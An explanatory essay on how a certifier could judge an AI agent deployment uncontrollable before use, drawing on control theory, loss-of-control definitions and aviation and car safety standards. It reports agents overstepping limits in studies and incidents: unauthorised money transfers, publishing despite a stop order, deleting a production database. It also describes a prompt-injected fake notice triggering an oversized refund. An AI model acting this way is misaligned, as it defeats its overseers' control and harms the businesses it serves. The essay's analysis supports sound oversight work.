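# Judging an AI deployment uncontrollable before it is used

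## What is being judged, and what "uncontrollable" can mean

Controllability, in engineering, is the degree to which an operator can direct a machine, hold it within limits and stop it. Engineers estimate it by calculation, simulation and trial before a machine enters service, because discovering a problem afterwards can kill people. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Someone has to decide from evidence whether such a system may be deployed. That person or body is the certifier, and may be part of the company, an outside auditor or a government office. The certifier could try to borrow methods from aviation, road vehicles, chemical and nuclear plants, and rocketry, but first needs to know what is being judged and which property is in doubt. People who write about AI disagree on both.

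### Agents and deployments

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on outside systems. Its core is a model, usually a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. Surrounding software runs the model in a loop. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, describes each step of this loop formally. At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t, updates its working context H_t (the text the model can currently read) and draws an action a_t ~ π(· | H_t), where the policy π assigns a probability to each possible action given that text. The action changes something outside the agent, and that change produces the observation for the next step. On long tasks, the history outgrows the space available for H_t, so the software condenses it into a summary.

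A person usually reads a chatbot's output before a mistake in it has any effect, but an agent's mistake can do harm directly, before anyone can step in, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts.

The refund agent is an invented example. A retailer lets it read customer records, send email and issue refunds of up to £200 each. It can issue up to 40 refunds a minute, so it can pay out up to £8,000 a minute. One employee, the overseer, has authority to direct, correct or stop it, and watches several such agents at once. Amazon's cloud division has launched similar refund-processing agents for customer service departments, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

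The judgement applies to the whole deployment, which includes the model and its tools, permissions, surroundings, safeguards and overseers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety lab Apollo Research, sort most of what surrounds the model into three categories. The deployment context is the use combined with the environment. A system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps select targets share an environment but have very different uses. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. The refund agent's connection to the payment system is an affordance, and its authority to pay up to £200 is a permission. The scheme has no category for overseers, though the number of agents each person watches may matter as much as any permission.

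Ying and colleagues measured how much these arrangements can change what agents do. They put five models through 1,200 simulated runs of six tasks, from sorting a mailbox to releasing software. Each task had fixed rules and could always be completed without breaking them. The researchers varied the urgency of the task, whether the summary in the model's context kept or dropped the rules, and whether the software made a forbidden action technically possible. Urgency mattered least. When a forbidden action was possible and the summary kept the rules, agents took unauthorised actions that affected the simulated world in 9% of 300 runs. When the summary dropped the rules, the figure was 55%. It was zero when no forbidden action was possible, which is nearly true by definition but is also why a hard limit is worth having.

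A further set of ten tasks included a customer refund in which the agent could transfer money without authority. Under time pressure and with the rules missing, the agents did so in 12 of 25 runs. When the rules were restored, they did so in none of 25, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. The researchers also deleted the rules on purpose, so these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary summarising would lose them. Still, restoring the rules, a change made wholly outside the model, took the same models on the same task from making unauthorised transfers about half the time to making them rarely or never.

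### Three properties under one word

"Controllable" can refer to at least three different properties. A deployment is steerable if the overseer can bring it to the desired outcomes. It is bounded if the overseer or the safeguards can keep it out of prohibited outcomes, whatever disturbs it. It is interruptible if someone can stop or override it soon enough to matter. Sources use these terms differently. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), for instance, uses "steerability" to mean that an agent exposes its decision points during a task and responds to human signals there, which can help achieve the desired outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

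Suppose the refund agent complies each time its overseer changes the policy, first to prefer store credit and then to be stricter about electronics. But the £200 limit exists only as a sentence in its instructions. When a customer pastes a fake notice from head office into a complaint, the agent pays out £2,000. The deployment was steerable, but it had no bound that could survive a disturbance.

If the payment software enforces the limit instead, rejecting anything above £200 and shutting off at a daily total, the retailer's losses are capped. But if the agent misreads the returns policy and turns away valid claims, and each rewording of the policy only shifts the errors to other customers, the overseer cannot get the refunds right. The deployment is then bounded but not steerable. Adding a switch that immediately revokes the agent's payment credentials makes it interruptible as well, but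 the overseer can still only leave the agent working badly or shut it off.

A deployment can also lack interruptibility. An agent might apply the right policy, keep every payment within the limit and stop instantly on command, but by then it may have sent an hour's refunds to a bank that will pay them anyway. At full speed, that is 2,400 refunds worth up to £480,000. Sometimes the agent itself doesn't stop. One of Ying and colleagues' tasks involved a software release with an order to stop, and the agents published anyway in 45 of the 100 runs where publishing was possible. Half of those 100 runs used summaries that omitted the rules, so missing information, rather than resistance to stopping, may explain much of the result.

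### The property and the event

"Uncontrollable" describes a deployment before anything has happened, much as "flammable" describes a curtain that may never burn. Loss of control is the event in which overseers can no longer direct, limit or stop a system. A deployment that nobody could stop may never need stopping, so a clean record is poor evidence of control.

Researchers differ widely over how large the event must be. For Ying and colleagues, it occurs when an agent takes an action it isn't authorised to take in its current state, the action changes something observable, and no safeguard interrupts the change, so one unauthorised refund is enough. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", and even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies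 the term only where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and puts ordinary unreliability under a separate heading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and explicitly includes cases in which people cede control passively.

Other definitions fall somewhere in between. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) bases its definition on whether developers can still reliably predict or steer the system. An assurance that no loss of control has occurred therefore means little unless the reader knows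 which definition was used.

Stix and colleagues grade the events in this range by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Deviation causes some harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. ("Bounded" here describes the damage, not boundedness in the sense above.) Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. To set the boundaries between these grades, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. All 12 lay above a threshold taken from a United States government risk assessment, about $1.4 billion after inflation. Eight counted as bounded and four as strict. Real incidents fall far below that threshold. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told to change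 nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues class both as deviations and argue that calling them loss of control would stretch the term too far.

That may be sensible for governments planning for emergencies. One weakness of the method is that it uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so its two axes show a single measurement. The larger problem for a certifier is that the scale grades outcomes. The refund agent would have to pay out wrongly at full speed for roughly three months to reach $1.4 billion, so nearly everything that could go wrong with it counts as a deviation, even if nobody can stop it. Stix and colleagues' practical advice to cut affordances and permissions down to what the task needs is more useful before deployment, because a certifier can check that without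 knowing how the model will behave.

### Unsafe, misaligned and uncontrollable

Safety concerns harm, so an agent can be safe even if nobody can control it. For example, an agent that chooses the background music in a shop could ignore every instruction and hurt nobody. An agent can also be fully under control and still be unsafe, as when an overseer uses a perfectly obedient refund agent to steal.

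The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a misaligned system as one whose goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society more broadly. Such a system might still stay within its limits if the payment software enforces them. Conversely, the agents that Ying and colleagues tested crossed their limits while still pursuing the legitimate task.

In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) base their definition of controllability on this separation. A deployed system is controllable if an authorised person can use explicit signals to halt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it works normally without such signals. Without the second condition, a program that did nothing would count as controllable. They list five requirements. The overseer's signals must take priority over the task (authority) and be able to stop the system in time (interruptibility).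 Control must be enforced during operation rather than depend on training alone (runtime enforceability), last through long tasks and many turns (persistence), and leave records that others can inspect (auditability).

Li and colleagues distinguish alignment, which shapes what a system does by default, from control, which is for cases where the default is wrong or disputed. They are answering the objection that a well-aligned model would defer to its overseers anyway, so that a failure to defer only shows that its alignment is unfinished. Their answer seems right about present systems, but it is less clear that alignment and control differ in kind. A model that could be relied on to defer would be controllable because it was aligned, and the remaining question would be how anyone could know in advance that it would defer.

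The definition doesn't cover the human's part, which is to notice that a signal is needed and send it. An agent that halts the instant it receives a stop command meets the definition even if its overseer is busy with several other agents and never notices that it needs stopping. Yielding also doesn't guarantee the desired result, since an agent may accept one redirection after another without ever getting the refunds right.

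### Control over which goal, and by whom

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work, including that of Stix and colleagues, describes loss of control without defining control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, and must not be a foregone conclusion. Wanting the sun to rise, for example, doesn't count, because it will rise anyway. An entity sets the goal and a system achieves it. In the refund case, the retailer is the entity and the whole deployment, including the overseer, is the system.

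Control then has four aspects, and each gives a certifier something to look for:

- The entity can set goals and reset them, as when the retailer changes its refund policy.
- The system has a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, so that someone or something sees a wrong refund, decides what to do and acts.
- The system has requisite variety, a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby for enough capacity to counter what the environment throws at it. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. One overseer facing several agents at 40 refunds a minute each may well lack it too.
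- The goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. If the agent's target is to close complaints quickly, it may refuse valid claims to get there.

This fills the gap in Li and colleagues' account by counting an inattentive overseer as a fault in the system. But Chin and colleagues observe that enforcing alignment on a part usually narrows how that part can respond to events. The £200 limit that stops a fraudulent £2,000 payment also stops a deserved one of £250, so the retailer gives up some steerability for boundedness.

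This generality makes the scheme vague. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. A certifier would have to choose numerical thresholds for each goal, since 95% reliability might be enough for answering emails within the hour but far too low for keeping payments under the limit. The scheme also includes interruptibility only as one way the intervention step can fail, by coming too late.

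Under this definition, a verdict about control must specify a goal and an entity. Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes when system s can reliably achieve plausible goal g, and an entity controls g if it has some such system available. The answer can be yes for one goal and no for another, even where one is a sub-goal of the other, and it can differ between people looking at the same deployment. With a daily cap in the payment software, the retailer's finance director may be firmly in control of monthly refund costs, while the overseer at the screen, whose goal is that each customer gets the right answer, may not be in control at all.

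## Controllability in control theory, and its application to language models

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has had an exact definition of controllability since 1960. It defines controllability as steerability, meaning that inputs can bring a system from any starting point to any chosen end point. Boundedness, which matters more for safety, has a separate definition. Researchers have recently tested language models for steerability, and a reader could easily mistake their results for evidence of boundedness.

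### Kalman's definition and test

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, asked which properties of a system limit what any controller can do with it. He described the system by its state, the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its behavior once the later inputs are known. For a car on a straight road, position and speed might suffice. A state is controllable if some sequence of inputs takes it to a chosen resting point, labelled zero, in a finite time. A system is completely controllable if all its states are controllable.

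For linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion, the definition turns into a calculation. Such a system obeys

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where x(t) lists the n state numbers at step t and u(t) is the input. The matrix A determines how the state develops by itself, and B determines where the input enters. In one step, an input can push the state in the direction B. Over two steps it can also push in the direction AB, because A has transformed the first push by the time the second arrives. Over n steps the available directions are B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and further steps add no new ones. The system is completely controllable exactly when these directions span the whole n-dimensional space, which means that the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Kalman proved this, in an equivalent form, for a single input and an invertible A. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability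 in Multivariable Control Systems*, gave a matching result for several inputs in continuous time.

Suppose a system has two state numbers, with A = diag(0.9, 1.2) and B = (1, 0). Without input, the first number shrinks by 10% at each step and the second grows by 20%. The input affects only the first. The directions B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.9, 0) lie along the same line, so the rank is 1 and the system fails the test. If the second number starts at 1, it exceeds 6 after ten steps and 38 after twenty, whatever input the operator applies.

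If 1.2 is replaced by 0.5, B and AB do not change, so the system still fails Kalman's test in the same way. But the second number now halves at each step, and after ten steps it is below a thousandth of its starting value. Engineers call a system stabilisable if every part that the input cannot influence decays towards zero like this. The operator cannot steer the second number but does not need to, so a system can fail Kalman's test without being dangerous. A certifier who learns that nobody can influence some part of a deployment still has to find out what that part does when left alone.

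Passing the test doesn't guarantee safety either, because the definition doesn't limit the strength of the inputs or the path the system takes. Kalman also considered limited inputs. With these, the operator keeps full control in directions where the system doesn't grow by itself, but in directions where it does, the operator can recover it only from within a bounded region. For example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) passes the test. If the input can't exceed 1 in either direction, the operator can bring x back to zero from any value between -5 and 5. At either limit, the strongest input only cancels the growth, and beyond it x keeps moving away from zero whatever the operator does.

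Gilbert showed that controllable systems can also form an uncontrollable whole. Suppose two identical systems, each controllable alone, receive the same input. The operator can move both together, but no input affects how the difference between their states evolves. A retailer that sends one policy text to two copies of the refund agent may have a similar problem. It can change how both behave, but perhaps not correct a discrepancy between them. The comparison is loose, since the agents are not linear systems, but it is a reason to test agents in the combination that will be deployed.

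### Observability

An overseer also has to know when to act, so observability matters as well as controllability. Kalman defined a system as completely observable if measuring its outputs over a finite time is enough to work out every number in its state. If the sensors read y(t) = Cx(t), the test is again whether a matrix has rank n, this time the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. Kalman proved that each system has a "dual" that is observable exactly when the original is controllable.

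If the system with A = diag(0.9, 1.2) has a sensor that reads only the first number, C = (1, 0), the rows of the observability matrix are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), so its rank is again 1. The overseer sees the reading settle down but can't see the second number growing by 20% a step.

Testing from outside wouldn't reveal the problem. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. A tester who started this system at rest, applied inputs and recorded the sensor readings would collect the same data as from the stable one-number system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t). Gilbert calls such concealed growth a hidden instability and warns that once the hidden quantities get large, they may damage the equipment or set off interactions that the linear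 model leaves out.

Testing a language model through its prompts and replies is an experiment of this kind. The theorem shows that even a perfect record of inputs and outputs can be compatible with both a stable system and an unstable one. It covers only linear systems, so it doesn't prove that a language model has hidden instabilities.

### The property that safety needs

For boundedness, it is not enough that the system is inside the permitted region now, since it may already be moving too fast to stop at the edge. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states, S, inside the permitted region. S is controlled invariant if, from every state in S, some available input keeps the next state in S for every disturbance that could occur. Writing f for the rule that produces the next state and w for the disturbance, the condition is:

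for every x in S, there is an input u such that for every w, f(x, u, w) is in S.

An operator who starts in S can stay there indefinitely by applying this rule at each step. The largest such set is called the viability kernel, although some writers use that name only for systems without disturbances.

Adding a disturbance w(t) of at most 0.2 in either direction to the growing system gives x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where u(t) is still at most 1 in either direction. Suppose the permitted region runs from −10 to 10. The kernel can be found by working backwards from these limits. At the upper limit, the best input against the worst disturbance takes x to 1.2x − 0.8, so the system is guaranteed to stay within 10 for one step only if x is at most 9, and for two steps only if x is at most about 8.2. Repeating the calculation shrinks this bound towards 4, since 1.2 × 4 − 0.8 = 4. The same holds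 at the lower limit, so the kernel runs from −4 to 4. A system at 4.5 is less than halfway to the limit, but under the worst disturbances it will cross 10 by the fourteenth step whatever the operator does.

The same reasoning applies to money. Suppose the retailer wants the refund agent to pay out no more than £20,000 a day. If the payment software checks the running total before each payment, every total up to £20,000 is safe, because the software can always reject the next payment. If the only safeguard is an overseer who needs one minute to stop the agent, the agent could pay out another £8,000 in that minute, so the overseer must order the stop by the time the total reaches £12,000.

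A system can fail Kalman's test and still have this property. In the harmless system above, with 0.5 in place of 1.2, the same disturbance can never push the second number beyond 0.4 if it starts within that range. Nobody can control that number, but it stays bounded anyway. If a system needs active control to stay inside a safe set, a monitor can enforce this while the system runs, for instance with a formula called a control barrier function.

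### Dialogue as a control process

Nobody can write down a usable A and B for a language model. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026), a study from Apple and two universities, treats the model as a black box and estimates from samples what users can make it produce. It argues that developers of prompting and training methods have taken for granted that the desired output is attainable, that it is attainable from any starting point, and that the output follows the request.

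In Cheng and colleagues' framework, the starting state x₀ is the text that opens a conversation. At each turn the user supplies an input u, normally a prompt, and the model produces a new state x_t, its reply. A fixed measuring function h maps the reply to a value y_t = h(x_t), such as its length or a formality score. The reachable set of x₀ at turn t contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce at that turn. The controllable set contains the values reachable from all starting states. Because a single starting state could make that set empty, the framework also uses a relaxed version, the α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting states.

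Two simplifications make it possible to estimate the sets. A model builds text from a finite vocabulary, so its output may never score exactly one third. The researchers therefore divide the range of values into N bins and allow an error of γ. They also ignore any bin that a run has a probability of less than p of hitting when the tester draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution.

The algorithm has four steps:

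1. Draw a starting state at random.
2. Run m conversations from it with randomly drawn inputs, and record which bins the results fall into.
3. Repeat this for k starting states.
4. Keep only the bins that turned up for every starting state.

The number of runs, m, follows from a short argument. If a bin has a probability of at least p, the chance that all m runs miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this no higher than an accepted failure rate δ_R gives

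m ≥ log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N. For the number of starting states, consider a bin that is reachable from fewer than 1 − α of them. It should survive k independent draws with probability below (1 − α)^k. Cheng and colleagues want the total weight of such false entries to stay below ε, except with probability δ_C. That leads to

k ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

and an overall confidence of at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k. Neither formula depends on how the model works. The researchers checked the formula for m on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, using 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the truth. The prescribed 104 runs met the promised 95% confidence, and about 40 would have been enough.

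### A case with two outcomes

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the refund agent's overseer can get it either to grant or to refuse a refund, whatever complaint opens the conversation. There are two outcomes, so N = 2. Let p = 0.01, α = 0.1, ε = δ_C = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.0005. Then

k ≥ log(0.0025) / log(0.9) = 56.9, so 57 starting complaints

m ≥ log(0.00025) / log(0.99) = 825.3, so 826 runs for each

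That makes about 47,000 runs, with a confidence of 0.95 × 0.9995⁵⁷, or roughly 92%. This many runs is practical for a text-only test, but may not be for an agent if each run takes an hour and needs a realistic copy of a payment system.

The procedure is less reliable when it finds that an outcome is not controllable. It can drop outcomes that belong in the α-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues state that it produces no false negatives. Suppose the overseer can obtain a refusal from 95% of complaints. Refusal then belongs in the set, because only 90% is required. But the algorithm keeps refusal only if the overseer can obtain it from all 57 sampled complaints, which happens with probability 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the tester would wrongly conclude that the overseer cannot reliably get a refusal. This is a serious flaw if the method is used to declare a deployment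 uncontrollable.

A positive answer can also mislead. An agent that ignored the overseer and granted or refused each refund by tossing a coin would pass as fully controllable, because both outcomes would turn up from every complaint. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that for random systems their guarantee concerns the distribution of results, not exact control. They measure calibration separately, as the correlation and the average distance between request and result. Those figures have to accompany the controllable set, because an obedient system and an erratic one can have the same set.

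### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, three small language models had to write a story with a given formality, from 0 (very casual) to 1 (very formal). A separate neural network scored each reply. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the formality it had produced and the formality the user wanted, for up to five turns. With only the request and this feedback, none of the models became fully controllable. When the first prompt also contained five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but not SmolLM3-3B, reached full controllability by the fifth turn, at 95% confidence and with α = 0.1.

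Feedback often failed to bring the replies closer to the target. When asked for a formality of 96.31%, Qwen3-4B scored 99.72%. After being told the error, it scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, and finally repeated a sentence it had already used.

When Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were prompted without examples, the controllable share of the range rose with model size. Calibration improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. Even the largest model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for guessing. All these language models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

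Counting was also hard for image models. The researchers requested between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with an automatic detector. For the best model, FLUX-s, the correlation between requested and detected counts was above 0.9, but the detected count was typically off by about 3.5 objects. Some of that error may come from the detector, since the method treats the measuring function as part of the system.

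Other tasks showed that being able to produce an outcome is different from following a request. Two image models could produce the full range of colour saturation, but their results had a correlation of less than 0.1 with what the user asked for. SmolLM3-3B had the opposite problem when asked for odd or even numbers, as it was accurate on average but not controllable. The rule that every sampled starting state must succeed could explain this, because a few failures barely change an average but are enough to remove an outcome from the set.

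Cheng and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for the distributions of inputs and starting states, and the measuring function, that they chose. In their experiments, adding five examples to the prompt took two models from partial to full controllability. If testers find that users cannot obtain an outcome, the reason may therefore be only that the testers didn't try the right prompt.

### Why this does not show that harm is out of reach

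The controllable set shows what a cooperative user can obtain from nearly any starting point. For a harmful outcome, the certifier needs to know whether anyone can obtain it from even one starting point. Suppose one complaint in twenty can lead the refund agent to pay out £2,000. The algorithm would almost certainly drop that payment from the controllable set, because most complaints don't lead to it. A tester looking for harm should instead pool the reachable sets, keeping every outcome that turned up.

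Even with pooling, the results would depend on the tester's choice of inputs. If the tester's distribution contains nothing like a fake notice from head office, the results won't show how the system responds to one. Cheng and colleagues suggest estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a future use of their method, but someone would still have to choose which attacks to include. Pooling could also miss rare outcomes. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful payment, there would be about a 62% chance that none of the 47,000 runs in the example above produced one.

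The method also measures only the value on a given turn. Overshooting the right formality earlier in a conversation is harmless, but an agent that ends the day with its accounts in order may have made a forbidden payment along the way. Controlled invariance rules this out because it requires the constraint to hold at every step and against every disturbance. GenCtrl also has no separate term for an opponent who acts while the user is trying to steer.

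### Loops within an agent

The experiments dealt with conversations and single images, whereas an agent also acts on the world. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as four nested processes, each of which runs many times within one step of the next. On the token axis, the model combines information from different positions in the text. On the depth axis, it passes the result through successive layers of its network. On the generation axis, it produces a reply piece by piece. On the interaction axis, it acts, the world responds, and the response becomes part of the next input. When a user asks for a flight to Boston and the model asks whether morning or afternoon would suit, that exchange is one step of interaction and contains a complete run of the other three processes.

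Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the interaction axis the hardest to control. On the token and depth axes, someone with access to the model can read its internal state and alter it directly. On the interaction axis, the controller can only add an intervention, such as a new prompt, and observe some feature of the resulting action. It can see only part of the state of the outside world, and nobody has an exact rule for how that world will respond. The refund overseer is in this position. Because the inner processes have already finished by the time an intervention on this axis takes effect, they want it to be the last line of defence. They also point out that researchers have so far designed controllers for one axis at a time, although a correction on one can disturb the others.

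*Controllable AI* proposes that regulators use results like GenCtrl's as certificates. It overstates their scope when it argues that, unlike a benchmark score, such a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". The sampling formulas are valid for any distribution, but each certificate describes only the distribution that the tester sampled, as Cheng and colleagues say. For example, *Controllable AI* presents about half the formality range as provably out of reach for Gemma3-4B when the prompt contains no examples, yet the same model covered the whole range when the prompt contained five.

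Their restatement of the method also changes the last step. It keeps outcomes that turn up for at least a chosen share of starting states, such as 90%, instead of all. This would keep many of the outcomes that GenCtrl wrongly drops, but the old formula for the number of starting states no longer applies. With 57 starting states, an outcome reachable from only 85% of all possible starting states would meet the 90% threshold about one time in eight. A certifier who adopted this version would need more starting states to justify the same confidence.

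Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study what happens when the AI system can change the controller itself. They imagine an AI agent inside the control loop of a physical machine, and define agency as the authority to alter parts of that loop during operation. By this definition, a system that runs without human help but follows a fixed rule is autonomous and has no agency. They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the powers of those below it:

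| Level | What the agent can change while running |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows a fixed policy |
| 2 | Its memory and internal settings |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses, from a fixed selection |
| 4 | How its tools and processing steps fit together |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of its own controller |

The refund agent would be at level 3 if it chose between looking up a record, sending an email and paying a refund. It would reach level 5 if it could also rewrite its own targets. A certifier can judge much of this from its permissions before the agent runs.

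Each added power uses up some of the system's stability. Suppose the machine returns to its resting point at a rate γ when the agent changes nothing. Eslami and Yu prove that it still returns there if

γ > (cost of adapting) + (cost of redesign) + (cost of delay) + (cost of switching strategies) + (cost of rearranging the workflow)

Switching uses up ln ν/τ of the budget γ, where ν measures how much a switch can set the system back and τ is the average time between switches. In an invented example, γ is 1 per second and ln ν is 0.6. If the agent can only switch, and there is no delay, switches must be more than 0.6 seconds apart on average. If adaptation uses up 0.3 of the budget and slow tool calls another 0.4, only 0.3 remains, and switches must be more than 2 seconds apart on average. An agent that always picks the strategy that looks best at the moment can therefore destabilise a machine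 by switching too often, even if the machine would be stable under any one of those strategies. In a simulation with two such strategies and no adaptation or delay, the formula gave a minimum safe interval of 1.30 seconds, and stability broke down at about 1.2 seconds.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that exceeds the budget may still be stable, and exceeding it wouldn't justify calling the system uncontrollable. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that the costs may be hard to estimate when the agent is a large language model, and their analysis assumes the agent never misreads an instruction. A more basic difficulty is that the theory requires a resting point and a measurable rate of return to it, and nobody has defined either for the refund agent handling a day's worth of customer complaints.

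## How aviation and the car industry test whether a person can keep control

Under Kalman's definition, a system is controllable if a suitable input exists, even if no person could find it in time. Pilots and drivers get tired, distracted and surprised, so aviation and the car industry also put people at the controls and record whether they keep control. These trials don't require equations describing the machine, so they are easier to apply to AI agents than Kalman's mathematics.

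### The test pilot's three questions

Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, gave test pilots a scale from 1 to 10 that became the international standard. The pilot flies a defined task, such as a landing approach, and then answers up to three questions in order:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, it gets a 10, which means that the pilot will lose control during some part of the required operation.
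2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, it gets a 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is it satisfactory without improvement? If not, it gets a 4, 5 or 6. If so, it gets a 1, 2 or 3.

Cooper and Harper illustrate the first question with a fighter pilot who can keep control only by giving the aircraft undivided attention. That aircraft is controllable in a narrow sense, but to answer yes for a whole phase of flight, the pilot must be able to keep control in all the required tasks "without sacrificing effort and attention to his overall duties". Those duties include navigation and radio calls, so an aircraft that takes all of the pilot's attention does not count as controllable for that phase.

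Suppose the overseer of the refund agent can catch every wrong refund when watching only that agent's log, but also has to watch five other agents and answer a telephone. By Cooper and Harper's condition, the deployment is uncontrollable. The retailer might make it controllable without changing the model by giving the overseer only one agent to watch.

Cooper and Harper also explain why good results are weak evidence of good handling. A pilot compensates for a poor aircraft by working harder, so two aircraft may land equally accurately even though one leaves its pilot no spare capacity. The difference may not appear until something else goes wrong. Likewise, an AI system could issue correct refunds for a month only because its overseer was working at full capacity.

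The ratings are subjective and give only an order, with no measured distance between steps, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. Cooper and Harper warned engineers against doing arithmetic with the ratings. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*, a NASA review by Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009), reports that the warning had mixed success. American military guidance for fixed-wing aircraft uses the median rating of three to six test pilots, while the Army's helicopter standard uses the average. Under the fixed-wing guidance, an aircraft in the lowest controllable band is not necessarily safe.

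Bailey and colleagues recommend three kinds of trial for vehicles that mostly fly themselves. In the first, pilots fly by hand every task that the automation will perform, so that they understand what it has to do. In the second, they take over partway through a task and either finish it or hand it back to the automation. In the third, they take over after the automation has failed, whether it has stopped or is doing something wrong. The retailer could copy all three. The first would help because an overseer who has never processed a refund by hand may not recognise a bad one.

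Bailey and colleagues also urge development teams to search deliberately for handling problems, including the effects of failures. Managers tend to resist this because it looks like an attempt to make the project fail. A handful of expert pilots can find many defects this way, but they are too few to show what share of ordinary operators would cope with them.

### Skill, strength and a minimum speed

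Certification rules limit how much an aircraft may demand of its pilot. Under section 25.143 of title 14 of the United States Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a large aeroplane must be safely controllable from takeoff to landing. The pilot must be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to another without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", even if the most critical engine suddenly fails. The rule sets numerical limits only for strength. A pilot using two hands may have to apply up to 75 pounds of force for a short time to raise or lower the nose, but no more than 10 pounds for a long time. Overseeing an AI agent takes no strength, so a certifier would have to find some way to measure skill and alertness.

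Section 25.149 defines a minimum control speed that test crews can measure. When an engine on one wing fails, the engine on the other side swings the nose round, and the pilot corrects with the rudder. The slower the aircraft, the less force the rudder produces. The minimum control speed is the lowest speed at which the pilot can keep control after the critical engine suddenly fails, and then fly straight with no more than 5 degrees of bank. At that speed, the pilot must be able to keep control with no more than 150 pounds of force on the rudder pedals, and to keep the heading from changing by more than 20 degrees without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

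The aeroplane may handle perfectly well below that speed as long as every engine runs, so crews can find the boundary only by shutting an engine down. The retailer could similarly look for the largest number of agents that one overseer can watch and still contain a sudden fault. That number would form one edge of the operating envelope, and it would not show up on ordinary days.

### How cars are rated

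ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, treats controllability as a property of a particular fault in a particular situation. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote its definition as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Guidance in the standard attaches percentages to three of its four classes:

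| Class | Description | Drivers who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

A fault that 89% of drivers could handle therefore belongs in the same class as one that nobody could handle. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that "drivers" here means average drivers in suitable condition with standard training.

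Engineers combine this class with two other ratings. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries. Exposure, which runs up to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Together, the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. When every rating is at least 1, the standard's table amounts to adding the three numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Higher levels require more rigorous design and testing (Monkhouse, 2022, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*).

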